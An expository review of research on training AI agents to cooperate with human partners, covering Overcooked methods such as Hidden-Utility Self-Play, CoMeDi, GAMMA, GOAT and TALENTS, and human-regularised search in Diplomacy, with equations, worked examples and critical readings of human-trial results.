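All these partners try to deliver as many soups as possible, though some do it badly. People may have other aims. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* illustrates this with a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can cook either three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook only onions. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool added onions to the pot and made the soup worthless.

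The paper's remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner a private reward. The reward is a weighted sum of events in the game,

*R* = *w*₁ × (event 1) + *w*₂ × (event 2) + …,

where the events include picking up an onion or delivering a soup. A random draw of the weights might create a partner that likes handling tomatoes, or one that dislikes delivering anything. Each such partner trains with a companion that pursues the game's real reward. The researchers then discard partners whose behaviour is too similar, add others trained with the entropy bonus, and train the final agent with the whole pool.

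The paper proves that for any fixed human policy, there is a hidden reward under which that policy is optimal. A hidden reward of zero for everything meets this condition because it makes every policy optimal, so the result does not imply that training will find the policies people use. The practical argument is more persuasive. A few weights representing likes and dislikes can describe much of what makes people's play differ, and they are far easier to sample than complete policies.

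In Distant Tomato, the resulting agent scored 277.9 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, while agents from three other pool-based methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The researchers also divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents, and they clearly preferred the new one. When they played for points, it scored about the same as its rivals in two of the three onion-only kitchens and higher in the third, Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with several recipes, it scored 382.5, against at most 323.5 for the others. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot whose first ingredient was a tomato, and it lost almost no performance with people who preferred onions.

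The gains were largest where people had a real choice of what to do, which supports the paper's diagnosis. But only about a dozen people played in each kitchen, so the differences between kitchens are uncertain. The method also depends on the designer listing the right events. If the list had left out tomatoes, no partner would have had a preference for them.

### Partners who cannot work together

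Two agents can take different actions and still follow the same convention. Sarkar and colleagues describe two teams of cooks who divide the work identically but walk to the counter by different routes. A measure that compares actions treats these as two strategies, although a cook from either team could join the other without trouble. Sarkar and colleagues therefore measure difference by compatibility. A new agent that scores well with an existing member of the pool adds little, while one that scores well with its own copy but badly with every existing member has found a new convention.

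CoMeDi trains agents one at a time, each to do well with a copy of itself and badly with the most compatible agent already in the pool. Taken literally, this goal encourages sabotage. An agent can put a plate in a strange place at the start of a cooking game and see whether its partner picks it up. Its copy will, and the two then cook as usual. Any other partner will ignore the plate, and the agent can then ruin the game. It now appears incompatible with everyone else, though it may cook exactly as they do. Such an agent contributes nothing to the pool, since people do not behave this way.

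To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues added games with two phases. In the first phase, the moves come at random from the agent's own copy or from the other agent, and do not count. At a random moment, without any signal, the copy takes over completely and the agent has to earn as much as it can from the position it is in. An unclaimed plate no longer reveals who the partner will be for the rest of the game, so an agent that reacts with sabotage often hurts its own score. The complete training objective is to maximise

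J(π, π) − α J(π, ρ) + β J_M(π, ρ),

where ρ is the most compatible existing agent, J_M is the score from the second phase of the mixed games, and α and β are weights.

The weight β needs careful tuning. In a small game where two players try to land on the same spot on a line, agents trained without mixed games deliberately stepped off the line in 16 per cent of their games with the other convention, incurring a large penalty. With β at 0.5, the agent stopped doing this and scored perfectly with a copy of itself. With β at 1, it behaved exactly like the earlier convention in 24 per cent of games, so the correction had also begun to remove the variety.

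For the human trial, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions and trained one agent to play well with itself while imitating all eight. In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with this agent. They averaged 2.48 with an agent from a version of the method without mixed games, 2.24 with one whose pool varied only in its actions, and 2.08 with a self-play agent (p < .001 against each). The average with an expert human partner was 3.25, narrowly below the new agent's (p = .045). The trial did not include Fictitious Co-Play or an agent trained with human data.

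In a rare check on what a pool covers, Sarkar and colleagues took 5,000 situations from the games with people and estimated which convention each one fitted. Fewer than half clearly belonged to a single convention. Of those, half fitted the first convention, which was plain self-play, and another quarter fitted the third. Three of the eight conventions were never the best match. Twenty participants mostly followed the first convention, but nobody followed one convention throughout. The pool thus included conventions that people did not use, and the agent had to cope with people who mixed the others.

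### Many worlds and one partner

Training can also vary the environment. In a fixed kitchen, two self-play agents can rely on a routine such as always using the top pot. If every game uses a different kitchen, no fixed routine works, and the agent has to respond to where things are and what its partner is doing. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tests this by training agents in self-play across many generated environments. The agents could then work with new partners in kitchens they had never seen. The paper reports successful cooperation with leading existing agents and with human users, and presents this as a challenge to the view that self-play cannot prepare an agent for strangers. Zhang and colleagues' later method, as its title indicates, combines varied kitchens with varied partners.

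Self-play has advanced furthest in driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic without any human driving data. The policy achieved the best results to date on three benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset), including tests built from recordings of real traffic. In the researchers' own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

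Self-play has worked in driving tests, even though human drivers have confused automated cars that coped well with each other. One plausible reason is that roads and traffic rules settle many conventions in advance. Drivers don't have to negotiate which side to drive on, whereas two cooks in a circular kitchen must agree on which way to go around. The tests also left out part of the difficulty because they all took place in simulation, where no live driver could grow impatient with the car, test its caution or learn to exploit it.

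### Making better use of the same pool

Some recent work keeps much the same pool of partners and changes the agent that learns from it. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) trained an agent with 16 self-play partners of varied styles and ability. One part of the agent uses the history of the game to select one of five or six "skills", and the other chooses the moves for that skill. Without further guidance, the skills all tend to become the same, so the researchers added a reward for making the moves under each skill differ from the agent's average behaviour. In Coordination Ring, for example, the agent can change skill according to whether its partner goes clockwise or anticlockwise.

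Ahmad and colleagues trained every method with the same partners, so their comparison separates the effect of the agent's design from that of the pool's quality. Paired with a proxy human in Cramped Room, their agent scored 148.8, while an ordinary agent trained as in Fictitious Co-Play scored 118.8. Their agent also scored between 5 and 44 points higher in the other four kitchens. A pool can therefore contain useful variety that a simpler agent does not fully exploit.

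The evidence from people is more limited. Twenty-four participants completed sessions with both the new agent and HiPT, an earlier two-part agent, and the new agent had the higher average score in every kitchen. Ahmad and colleagues put the improvement at 22 to 47 per cent, but the averages they report imply 30 to 75 per cent. They give no measure of spread or significance for these results. HiPT was also easier to beat than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had outscored it with the proxy human in all five kitchens but was never paired with participants.

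### Can a pool ever be large enough?

Critics of this approach can point out that no training run can include more than a minute fraction of the possible policies. A cook has six possible actions at each step, so even a kitchen with only 1,000 distinct situations would allow 6¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to each situation, a number with 779 digits. Each new ingredient or tool adds to the total.

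The problem is smaller than the count implies, because most of these policies are useless or differ only in ways that do not affect a partner. An agent that can work with one cook can usually work with another who takes a slightly different route to the onions. CoMeDi therefore ignores differences that leave the score unchanged. Hidden rewards also reduce the problem. Ten kinds of event with three possible weights each give 59,049 combinations, many of which lead to the same behaviour. The pool need not be fixed either, since the methods GAMMA and GOAT use generative models to produce new partners during training.

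Strouse and colleagues' results with pools of different sizes give some support to this reply. With a proxy human, deliveries rose as they added self-play agents, but levelled off at about 32:

| Self-play agents in the pool | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deliveries | 8.4 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 |

If the agent had needed to train with a large share of all possible policies, a pool of 128 agents should have been much better than one of 32. But the pool may still not cover everything people do. Performance may have plateaued only because further self-play runs repeat conventions already in the pool, or because the proxy human's behaviour is too narrow to reveal what is missing.

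This happened in Distant Tomato, where the agents trained with 36 policies failed completely with a partner who wanted tomatoes. More policies of the same kind would not have helped, because they too would have learned to cook onions. Someone had to realise that a person might prefer tomatoes and change the training accordingly.

In a small kitchen, a designer can list most of the things a person might care about. Strouse and colleagues concede that more complex games may require an unrealistically large pool of training partners, and that any method without human data may produce poor partners if people approach a task with aims that its reward does not capture. The coverage argument is therefore most convincing for small tasks with clear goals. For other tasks, developers need to find out which kinds of behaviour their pool lacks, and the most direct way is to watch people do the task.

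## The case for combining human and artificial partners

Recordings of people can reveal behaviour that a pool of artificial partners lacks, such as a preference for cooking tomato soup. But a single model trained to imitate many people's recordings can lose much of this information.

Suppose that half the players in a circular kitchen always go clockwise and the other half always go anticlockwise. A clone that has no memory, and no way to tell whose game it is copying, can learn only one probability, *p*, of going clockwise. Behavioural cloning chooses the *p* that makes the recorded moves most likely, which is the share of clockwise moves in the recordings, or ½. The clone then chooses afresh at every step, and the chance that it keeps one direction for ten steps is

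2 × (½)¹⁰ = 2/1024,

or about 0.2 per cent. Every real player does this every time.

More recordings would not help, because ½ is already the best prediction such a clone can make. An agent that trains with it gets used to a partner who keeps turning round, and never practises with one who sticks to a route. (A clone that can see which way the player is facing may do better, but it can still lose the direction when the player turns to pick up an onion.)

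### A hidden variable for style

Adding a variable, *z*, that represents the player's style and stays fixed for a whole game solves this problem. In the example, *z* is either "clockwise" or "anticlockwise", each with probability ½. The model gives each real player's ten moves a probability of ½, compared with 1/1024 under the clone, and it never changes direction halfway through a game.

Nobody labels recordings by style, so the model has to discover the styles itself. GAMMA, which Liang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn together. The encoder takes a recording of one player's game and produces a range of plausible values for *z*, which here is a list of 16 numbers. The decoder takes a value of *z* and the player's game so far, and predicts the next move.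 For each recorded game τ, training maximises

E[ Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *z*, τ up to *t*) ] − β KL( *q*(*z* | τ) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where *q* is the encoder's distribution over *z*, *p* is the probability that the decoder gives to the player's actual move *a*ₜ, and E is the average over values of *z* drawn from *q*.

The sum measures how well the decoder predicts the player's moves. It is the usual behavioural cloning objective, except that the decoder also takes *z* as an input.

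The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero for each of the 16 numbers. Penalising this distance makes the codes overlap and fill the space, so a random value of *z* usually produces a sensible player. Without the penalty, the encoder could give every recorded game its own isolated code, and a random value would probably fall in a gap between codes, where the decoder has not been trained.

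The weight β must be chosen with some care. In the circular kitchen, a decoder with no memory and no *z* gives each of ten moves probability ½, which adds 10 × log 2, or about 6.9, to the reconstruction loss. Storing the direction in *z* removes all of this loss and adds at least log 2, or about 0.7, to the KL term. But GAMMA's decoder also receives the player's earlier moves, so it can infer the direction after one step, and *z* then reduces the reconstruction loss by only 0.7. If β is 1 or more, the KL penalty cancels that reduction, so using *z* does not lower the total loss. Liang and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the KL term near a target, which was 32 in all but one case.

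### A new partner for every game

At the start of each training game, GAMMA draws a value of *z* from the standard normal distribution, and the decoder plays a partner with that style until the game ends. If μ_*z* is the partner that *z* produces, the cooperating agent learns a policy π that maximises the average of J(π, μ_*z*) over all values of *z*. The agent doesn't see *z*, so it has to infer its partner's style from the partner's moves. When Liang and colleagues revealed *z* to the agent, it learned faster at first, but its score fell later in training.

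The recordings can come from artificial agents. For Fictitious Co-Play, the researchers trained eight self-play agents, kept three checkpoints of each, and recorded 100,000 games between members of this pool. An agent trained directly with the pool would play with the same 24 partners throughout, whereas GAMMA's agent plays with a new partner in every game, including some whose style lies between those of the original agents.

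The recordings can also come from people, but far fewer human recordings are available. Counter Circuit had 15 human games of about 1,200 steps, and the researchers collected 38 shorter games for a new kitchen. They therefore trained the model on artificial play, then adjusted it with the human games. They also passed the human games through the encoder, averaged the resulting codes to get *z̄*, and drew training partners from a normal distribution centred on *z̄* instead of zero. The agent then spends less of its training on artificial styles that no person uses.

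This steering moves the centre of the distribution but does not change its shape. Suppose one of the 16 numbers is near +1 for clockwise players and near −1 for anticlockwise players. If people are evenly split, their average is 0, where the distribution was already centred. Steering can therefore make partners more like people in ways most people share, such as frequent pauses, but it does not reproduce how people divide into groups.

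Adjusting the model with so few games also risks overfitting. In earlier human results, which the published ones replaced, a version that adjusted both the encoder and the decoder scored 91.84 in Counter Circuit but only 34.05 in the new kitchen, where a version that adjusted only the decoder scored 103.76. Liang and colleagues suspect that the full adjustment overfitted the human games, and a larger β largely solved the problem.

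### Nine agents in two kitchens

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to play one-minute games with nine agents in random order. The participants played in Counter Circuit and the new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, which has the same kind of loop but offers tomatoes as well as onions. In the new kitchen, a player who misreads a partner's plan can ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. The table gives the agents' average scores with people.

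| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.24 | 34.35 |
| GAMMA model of that pool | 57.87 | 65.36 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.87 | 27.11 |
| GAMMA model of that pool | 72.17 | 34.72 |
| Maximum Entropy pool | 76.19 | 64.02 |
| GAMMA model of that pool | 81.10 | 88.30 |
| Human clone | 53.51 | 85.26 |
| GAMMA model of human games | 59.67 | 77.53 |
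| GAMMA model of Maximum Entropy pool, steered by human games | 91.11 | 93.09 |

Replacing a pool with a model of the same pool raised the score in all six comparisons. The gains were statistically significant in all but one, the Maximum Entropy pool in Counter Circuit (p = .64).

The results are less favourable when the model was trained only on human data. It did better than the clone in Counter Circuit (p = .01) but worse in Multi-strategy Counter, though not significantly (p = .07). The problem GAMMA was meant to fix may matter less than expected in that kitchen, or 38 short games may be too few for the model to learn people's styles.

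In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent trained with a clone scored highest among the existing methods, a third more than the agent trained with the Maximum Entropy pool and more than twice as much as the one trained with Fictitious Co-Play. By contrast, Strouse and colleagues found that their Fictitious Co-Play agent beat one trained with a clone, but they used 32 self-play agents, while this trial used eight.

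The steered agent had the highest average in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues put its lead over the strongest existing methods at 60 and 43 per cent, but their own scores show smaller leads. In Counter Circuit, it led the strongest existing method, the Maximum Entropy pool, by 20 per cent (p < .001), and the 60 per cent figure fits its lead over CoMeDi. In Multi-strategy Counter, the steered agent led the agent trained with a clone by 9 per cent, which was not significant (p = .43), and the best artificial pool by 45 per cent.

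The effect of the human games is better measured by comparing the steered agent with the one trained on an unsteered model of the same Maximum Entropy pool. The steered agent scored 12 per cent more in Counter Circuit and 5 per cent more in Multi-strategy Counter. The paper reports no significance test, but the published standard errors suggest that the difference in Counter Circuit, at about 2.8 times its uncertainty, is probably real, while the one in Multi-strategy Counter, at about 1.2 times, could be chance. In the new kitchen, most of the improvement over the original pool came from modelling the pool, before training used any human data.

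Participants' opinions mostly followed the scores, but in Multi-strategy Counter they rated the agent trained on a GAMMA model of human games more favourably than the one trained with a clone, even though they scored less with the GAMMA agent. One participant noticed that an agent began leaving onions on the counter after the participant had done so, and concluded that it had learned from them. This agent had trained on a GAMMA model of the Fictitious Co-Play pool, so it had learned to respond to a partner's habits without training on any human play.

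### A pool that never used tomatoes

GAMMA can blend the styles in its recordings, but in Multi-strategy Counter it did not produce a style that was missing from them. The CoMeDi pool contained no agent that cooked with tomatoes, and the model trained on that pool produced none either. The agent trained with that model scored only 34.72 with people.

Liang and colleagues trace the omission to CoMeDi's protection against sabotage. In its mixed games, a new agent and an existing one that cook with different ingredients can leave a pot that nobody can turn into a valid soup. The new agent scores badly from that position however well it plays, which discourages CoMeDi from adding a tomato cook once the pool contains an onion cook. A diverse pool ought to represent this kind of incompatibility, since people may also want different soups.

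A few recordings of people cooking tomato soup might have fixed this model. Liang and colleagues report steering only for other pools, so their results leave open whether human data can supply a strategy that is completely absent from the artificial play. The results do show that people who build a pool need to check what is in it before they model it.

### Searching for partners with high regret

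GAMMA chooses its partners at random, so an agent that has already mastered most styles spends much of its training with partners from which it learns little. Selecting the partners with whom it scores worst would favour those that sabotage the game, since that is the surest way for a partner to lower the score in a common-payoff game. The agent cannot learn to cooperate with such partners.

GOAT, short for Generative Online Adversarial Training, looks for partners who are difficult but capable. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, measure this with regret, which usually means the gap between the result someone achieved and the best they could have achieved. For a learner with policy π and a partner with policy ρ, they define it as

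Regret(ρ, π) = J(ρ, ρ) − J(ρ, π).

The partner's score with its own copy stands in for the best achievable result. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Partner | Score with its own copy | Score with the learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a convention the learner does not know | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Uses a convention the learner knows | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Ruins every game | 0 | 0 | 0 |

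A search for the partner with which the learner scores lowest would pick the saboteur. A search for the highest regret picks the partner with the unfamiliar convention, because that partner scores 100 points with its own copy, so good cooperation with it is possible. Once the learner has mastered the convention, this partner's regret falls and the search moves to other partners.

Regret alone does not prevent the sabotage that CoMeDi had to guard against, since a partner that cooperates only with its own copy has very high regret. GOAT therefore starts with a trained GAMMA model and freezes the decoder, so that the search cannot change how partners play. A small separate network, the adversary, changes a random value of *z* to *z′*. The decoder then plays two games with style *z′*, one with its own copy and one with the learner. The adversary is trained to raise the regret and the learner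 to lower it. The learner has no influence on J(ρ, ρ), so it can lower the regret only by scoring more with the partner. A penalty keeps *z′* from moving too far from the values of *z* on which the decoder trained.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that the model cannot produce deliberate saboteurs because it learned only from cooperative play. It can still produce useless partners. When they had the adversary minimise the score instead of maximising regret, it settled on one small region of the model, where one of the partners stood in a corner. The adversary that maximised regret moved between several regions during training, and the learner it produced scored higher with a proxy human in Multi-strategy Counter.

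However, the partner's score with its own copy is an imperfect substitute for the best achievable result. Suppose a person only puts out onions and leaves everything else to the agent, as one participant in GAMMA's trial reported doing. Two such players deliver no soup, so J(ρ, ρ) is 0. The same player might score 80 with a good cook and 20 with a poor one. The poor cook loses the team 60 points, but its regret by this definition is 0 − 20 = −20. GOAT would have no basis for choosing this partner for practice, although people like this exist and an agent can do well or badly with them. The same applies to partners who stand still for long periods, whose inclusion made a large difference to Fictitious Co-Play.

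### GOAT with 40 people

Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 participants from Prolific in the same two kitchens as the GAMMA trial. Each participant played six rounds, with GOAT and five other agents in random order. The strongest of the other five was an agent trained on a GAMMA model of a Maximum Entropy pool.

In Counter Circuit, GOAT did not differ significantly from this agent (p = .35) or from one trained directly with the Maximum Entropy pool. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score. The earlier trial gives some reason to doubt this, because people in that trial scored 12 per cent more with the steered version of GAMMA, which GOAT's trial did not include.

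In Multi-strategy Counter, people scored 38 per cent more with GOAT than with the previous best agent, a highly significant difference. The exact p-values are hard to trust. The p-value for the comparison with CoMeDi, about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, is implausibly small for 40 participants, so the test probably treated repeated observations of the same person as independent. The gain is large enough that it may well hold up under a more careful analysis, but the trial gives a poor idea of its uncertainty.

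GOAT's generative model learned only from artificial agents, so the result supports searching such a model for difficult partners but is not evidence for adding human data. The adversary could also search a model that had learned from both artificial agents and people. It might then find the human styles that the agent handles worst, which neither random draws nor steering towards the average person would do.

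### Inferring the partner's style during a game

GAMMA's agent has to learn by itself how to recognise a partner's style. In TALENTS, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, the agent uses the generative model for this as well. The researchers sort the model's codes into clusters of similar players and tell the agent during training which cluster its partner comes from. When the agent meets a stranger, the decoder predicts the stranger's next move once for each cluster, and the clusters that predict well gain weight. For cluster *c*, the weight *w* changes after every move in two steps:

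*w̃*_*c* ∝ *w*_*c* × (probability that *c* gave to the move)^η,

*w*_*c* = (1 − α) *w̃*_*c* + α/*K*,

where η sets the speed of learning, *K* is the number of clusters, and the *w̃* are scaled to add up to 1. The agent then acts as if its partner belonged to the cluster with the most weight.

The small share α/*K* matters when people change their minds. For example, a clockwise and an anticlockwise cluster might each give a probability of 0.9 to moves in their own direction and 0.1 to the others, with η = 1. Without the share, ten clockwise moves make the clockwise cluster 9¹⁰ times as likely as the other. If the player then reverses direction, the agent needs eleven anticlockwise moves before it favours the anticlockwise cluster. With α = 0.05, the anticlockwise weight never falls below 0.025, and two moves are enough. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the partner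 halfway through a game. The version without the share failed to update its estimate and scored less in the second half.

They then recruited 119 people, who each played a four-minute game with each of three agents. TALENTS, trained without any human data, scored higher than both GAMMA and an agent trained directly with a pool (p < .05 for each). Judging by the published statistics, only about 86 participants remained in the score comparison after the researchers removed inactive players. TALENTS did less well in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where the agent trained directly with a pool beat both generative methods in tests with artificial partners. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many unhelpful partners that a generative model produces. No player can complete a dish alone in that kitchen, so an agent with an unhelpful partner scores nothing and learns little.

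### When the partner is out of sight

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report the most direct outside test of GAMMA and GOAT in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. They adapted the cooking game from the TALENTS study, in which two players make burritos, so that each player sees only a 7 × 7 window around their character. They retrained both methods for this limited view, using artificial recordings, and compared them with their own method, PIP. Sixty-six people played a two-minute game with each agent.

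| | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 355.7 | 370.4 | 476.0 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 10 | 8 | 48 |
| Overall rating, out of 7 | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

GOAT's average score was only 4 per cent above GAMMA's, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score, and participants rated GOAT lower in all six survey categories. With artificial partners, GOAT scored more than GAMMA in three of the four burrito kitchens, though the gain was clear only in the circular one, and less in a limited-view version of Overcooked and in a mining game. GOAT's large advantage in Multi-strategy Counter did not carry over to these games. However, Yang, Jeong and colleagues trained both rivals themselves, and another team's version of a method may perform less well than the original.

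PIP changes both the partner model and the agent that learns from it. The partner model is trained with help from a second model that receives everything either player can see, which makes partners' styles easier to tell apart. The agent also estimates its hidden partner's position and next action. In one kitchen with artificial partners, GAMMA scored 163.3. The score rose to 181.6 with only the better partner model, 183.1 with only the agent's estimates, and 249.0 with both.

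PIP's results suggest that a generative model is more useful when the agent can identify the partner it is playing with. It is less clear where the gains in ordinary Overcooked come from. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that most failures with unfamiliar partners in the ordinary game come from agents reaching positions they had not met in training. Generated partners may therefore help partly by leading the agent into more positions, whether or not they play like real people.

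## The case for keeping training close to human play

In Overcooked, people have good reason to adapt to an unfamiliar partner because every soup earns both cooks the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, other players may not adapt to someone who misreads them, and may even target that player. An agent in such a game needs to know how people choose allies, signal their intentions and respond to betrayal, which the rules do not determine.

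Researchers usually use self-play to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes little difference which equilibrium self-play finds, because they all guarantee a player the same minimum score. Games with more players or shared interests can have many equilibria, and a policy from one may do badly among players who follow another.

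Suppose two allies want to attack a third player in either the north or the south, and the attack succeeds only if both choose the same front. Coordinating on either front is an equilibrium. If people choose north nine times in ten, an agent that has learned to go north succeeds 90 per cent of the time with human allies, compared with 10 per cent for one that has learned to go south. Self-play doesn't reveal this difference because both agents always succeed when paired with copies of themselves, as with the levers in Hu and colleagues' game.

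### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each turn, all the players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another unit across water or support a neighbouring unit, including another player's. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their orders. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The scores add up to 1, so the players cannot all gain, but any two can gain at the others' expense.

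In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. They first used a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and the enormous number of possible orders but removes alliances. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before playing 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

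In the seven-player game, equally good players would each average about 14.3 per cent. The comparison agent, SearchBot, plans with models learned from human games. One DORA among six SearchBots averaged 11.0 per cent, while one SearchBot among six DORAs averaged only 1.1 per cent. DORA therefore did very well when most of the other players were also DORAs, but slightly worse than average when the others had learned from people.

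DORA's weak result among SearchBots could simply mean that it was a weaker player, but a second training run makes this explanation less likely. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another DORA from a different random starting point and placed one copy of each version among six copies of the other. The lone agents averaged 7.5 and 3.2 per cent. A difference in strength could explain one of these scores but not both, so the two runs had probably settled on incompatible ways of playing. (Neither was necessarily an exact equilibrium. Even in the two-player game, an agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90 per cent of the time.)

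The starting point also mattered. Another agent began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, but still drew its candidate orders from the original human-trained network. It averaged 36.3 per cent in games with six SearchBots, but only 3.2 per cent in games with six DORAs.

### The human-regularised policy

An agent that starts from human play can still drift away from it during self-play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, add a lasting penalty for moving away from human behaviour. They first clone a policy τ, called the anchor, from human games. Let Q(*a*) be the expected value of action *a*. The human-regularised policy π is the one that maximises

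Σ π(*a*) Q(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) log( π(*a*) / τ(*a*) ).

The first sum is the policy's expected value. The second is its KL divergence from the anchor, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The probabilities π(*a*) must add up to 1. Adding a multiplier μ for this condition and setting the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) to zero gives

Q(*a*) − λ log( π(*a*) / τ(*a*) ) − λ − μ = 0.

Solving for π(*a*) gives τ(*a*) exp(Q(*a*)/λ) multiplied by a factor that is the same for every action. That factor only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so

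π(*a*) = τ(*a*) exp(Q(*a*)/λ) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of τ(*a*) exp(Q(*a*)/λ) over all the actions.

For example, suppose people choose a cautious order 90 per cent of the time and a bold one 10 per cent of the time, giving τ = (0.9, 0.1), but the bold order is worth 2 and the cautious one 1. With λ = 1, the two terms are 0.9*e*¹ ≈ 2.45 and 0.1*e*² ≈ 0.74, and the policy is about (0.77, 0.23). It chooses the bold order more often than people do but still usually chooses the cautious one. With λ = 0.2, the terms are 0.9*e*⁵ ≈ 134 and 0.1*e*¹⁰ ≈ 2,203, and the policy becomes about (0.06, 0.94). A very large λ makes the policy nearly identical to the clone, and a λ close to zero gives a policy that almost always takes the most valuable action.

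If both orders were worth the same, the exponential terms would cancel and the policy would stay at (0.9, 0.1) for any λ. The method therefore suits games with many conventions, because the agent can improve on human play where one action is clearly better and still follow human conventions where several actions would work equally well.

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, so on each turn the algorithm simulates repeated choices by all the players. Each player weighs an action's average value so far against staying close to the anchor. Jacob and colleagues prove that the players' policies converge to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

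### How strong the pull should be

The right size for λ depends on the scale of the rewards. A Diplomacy score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one order gives a player an expected score 0.05 higher than another. With λ = 0.1, this advantage multiplies the odds of choosing the better order by *e*^0.5, or about 1.6. With λ = 0.001, it multiplies them by *e*^50, and the anchor's preference hardly matters.

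If λ is too small, self-play can again settle on a convention that people do not use. In the example of the two fronts, let both allies follow the human-regularised policy with τ = (0.9, 0.1), and let *p* be the probability that each goes north. Going north is worth *p*, the chance that the other ally does the same, and going south is worth 1 − *p*. In equilibrium,

*p* / (1 − *p*) = 9 exp( (2*p* − 1)/λ ).

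With λ = 1, the only solution is *p* ≈ 0.96, so the allies follow the human convention slightly more reliably than people do. Once λ falls below about 0.18, a second stable solution appears in which both allies almost always go south. At λ = 0.1, the allies in this solution go north less than once in a thousand attempts. The penalty still applies, but the benefit of matching an ally who goes south outweighs it.

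Jacob and colleagues also prove a loose limit on how far the final policy can be from the anchor. For a game with a maximum reward of 1 and λ = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 10, enough for a policy that always takes an action the clone would choose once in 22,000 turns. Researchers therefore have to choose λ by experiment, usually by checking how well the resulting policy plays and predicts human moves.

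Playing well and predicting human play do not always conflict. In chess, a clone correctly predicted 53.2 per cent of moves by players rated 1900 to 1999, and adding a search with a similar penalty raised this to 54.3 per cent while making the clone much stronger. In Diplomacy, a policy with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. A policy with λ = 0.001 scored more and predicted people better than a search with no penalty.

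The best λ also varies with skill. In chess, the pull towards the clone that best predicted players' moves was weaker for players rated around 1900 than for those rated 1100 or 1500. This makes sense if stronger players plan further ahead and notice smaller differences in value. A single λ therefore cannot represent everyone in a group of mixed ability.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced the single value of λ with a range. During search, each simulated player draws a random λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, so some stay close to human habits and others play for the highest score. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses the same idea in Hanabi and keeps the original clone as a fixed reference to prevent drift.

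### Diplodocus among human players

Bakhtin and colleagues used this search throughout self-play to train two agents, both called Diplodocus. The High version trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and the Low version with 0.0001 and 0.1. During a game, the agent models the other players as having a mixture of λ values but, after the opening turn, uses 0.0001 for its own orders. It can therefore play unlike a person, as long as its orders work against players who behave roughly like people.

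In the human tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. Four agents played 50 games each: DORA, the two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to a human clone. The players were anonymous and knew that one of them was an AI, but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour, not by result, to discourage collusion.

| Player | Games | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 regular players |
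|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking includes the agents and everyone who played at least five games, and it accounts for opponents' strength and the country each player had. Two people averaged more than Diplodocus, but they played only three games between them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

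The tournament gives good evidence that human data helped. Diplodocus-High scored 14 percentage points more than DORA, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Its lead over BRBot was only 4 points, less than the standard error, so the tournament does not establish that the new method beats training against a clone.

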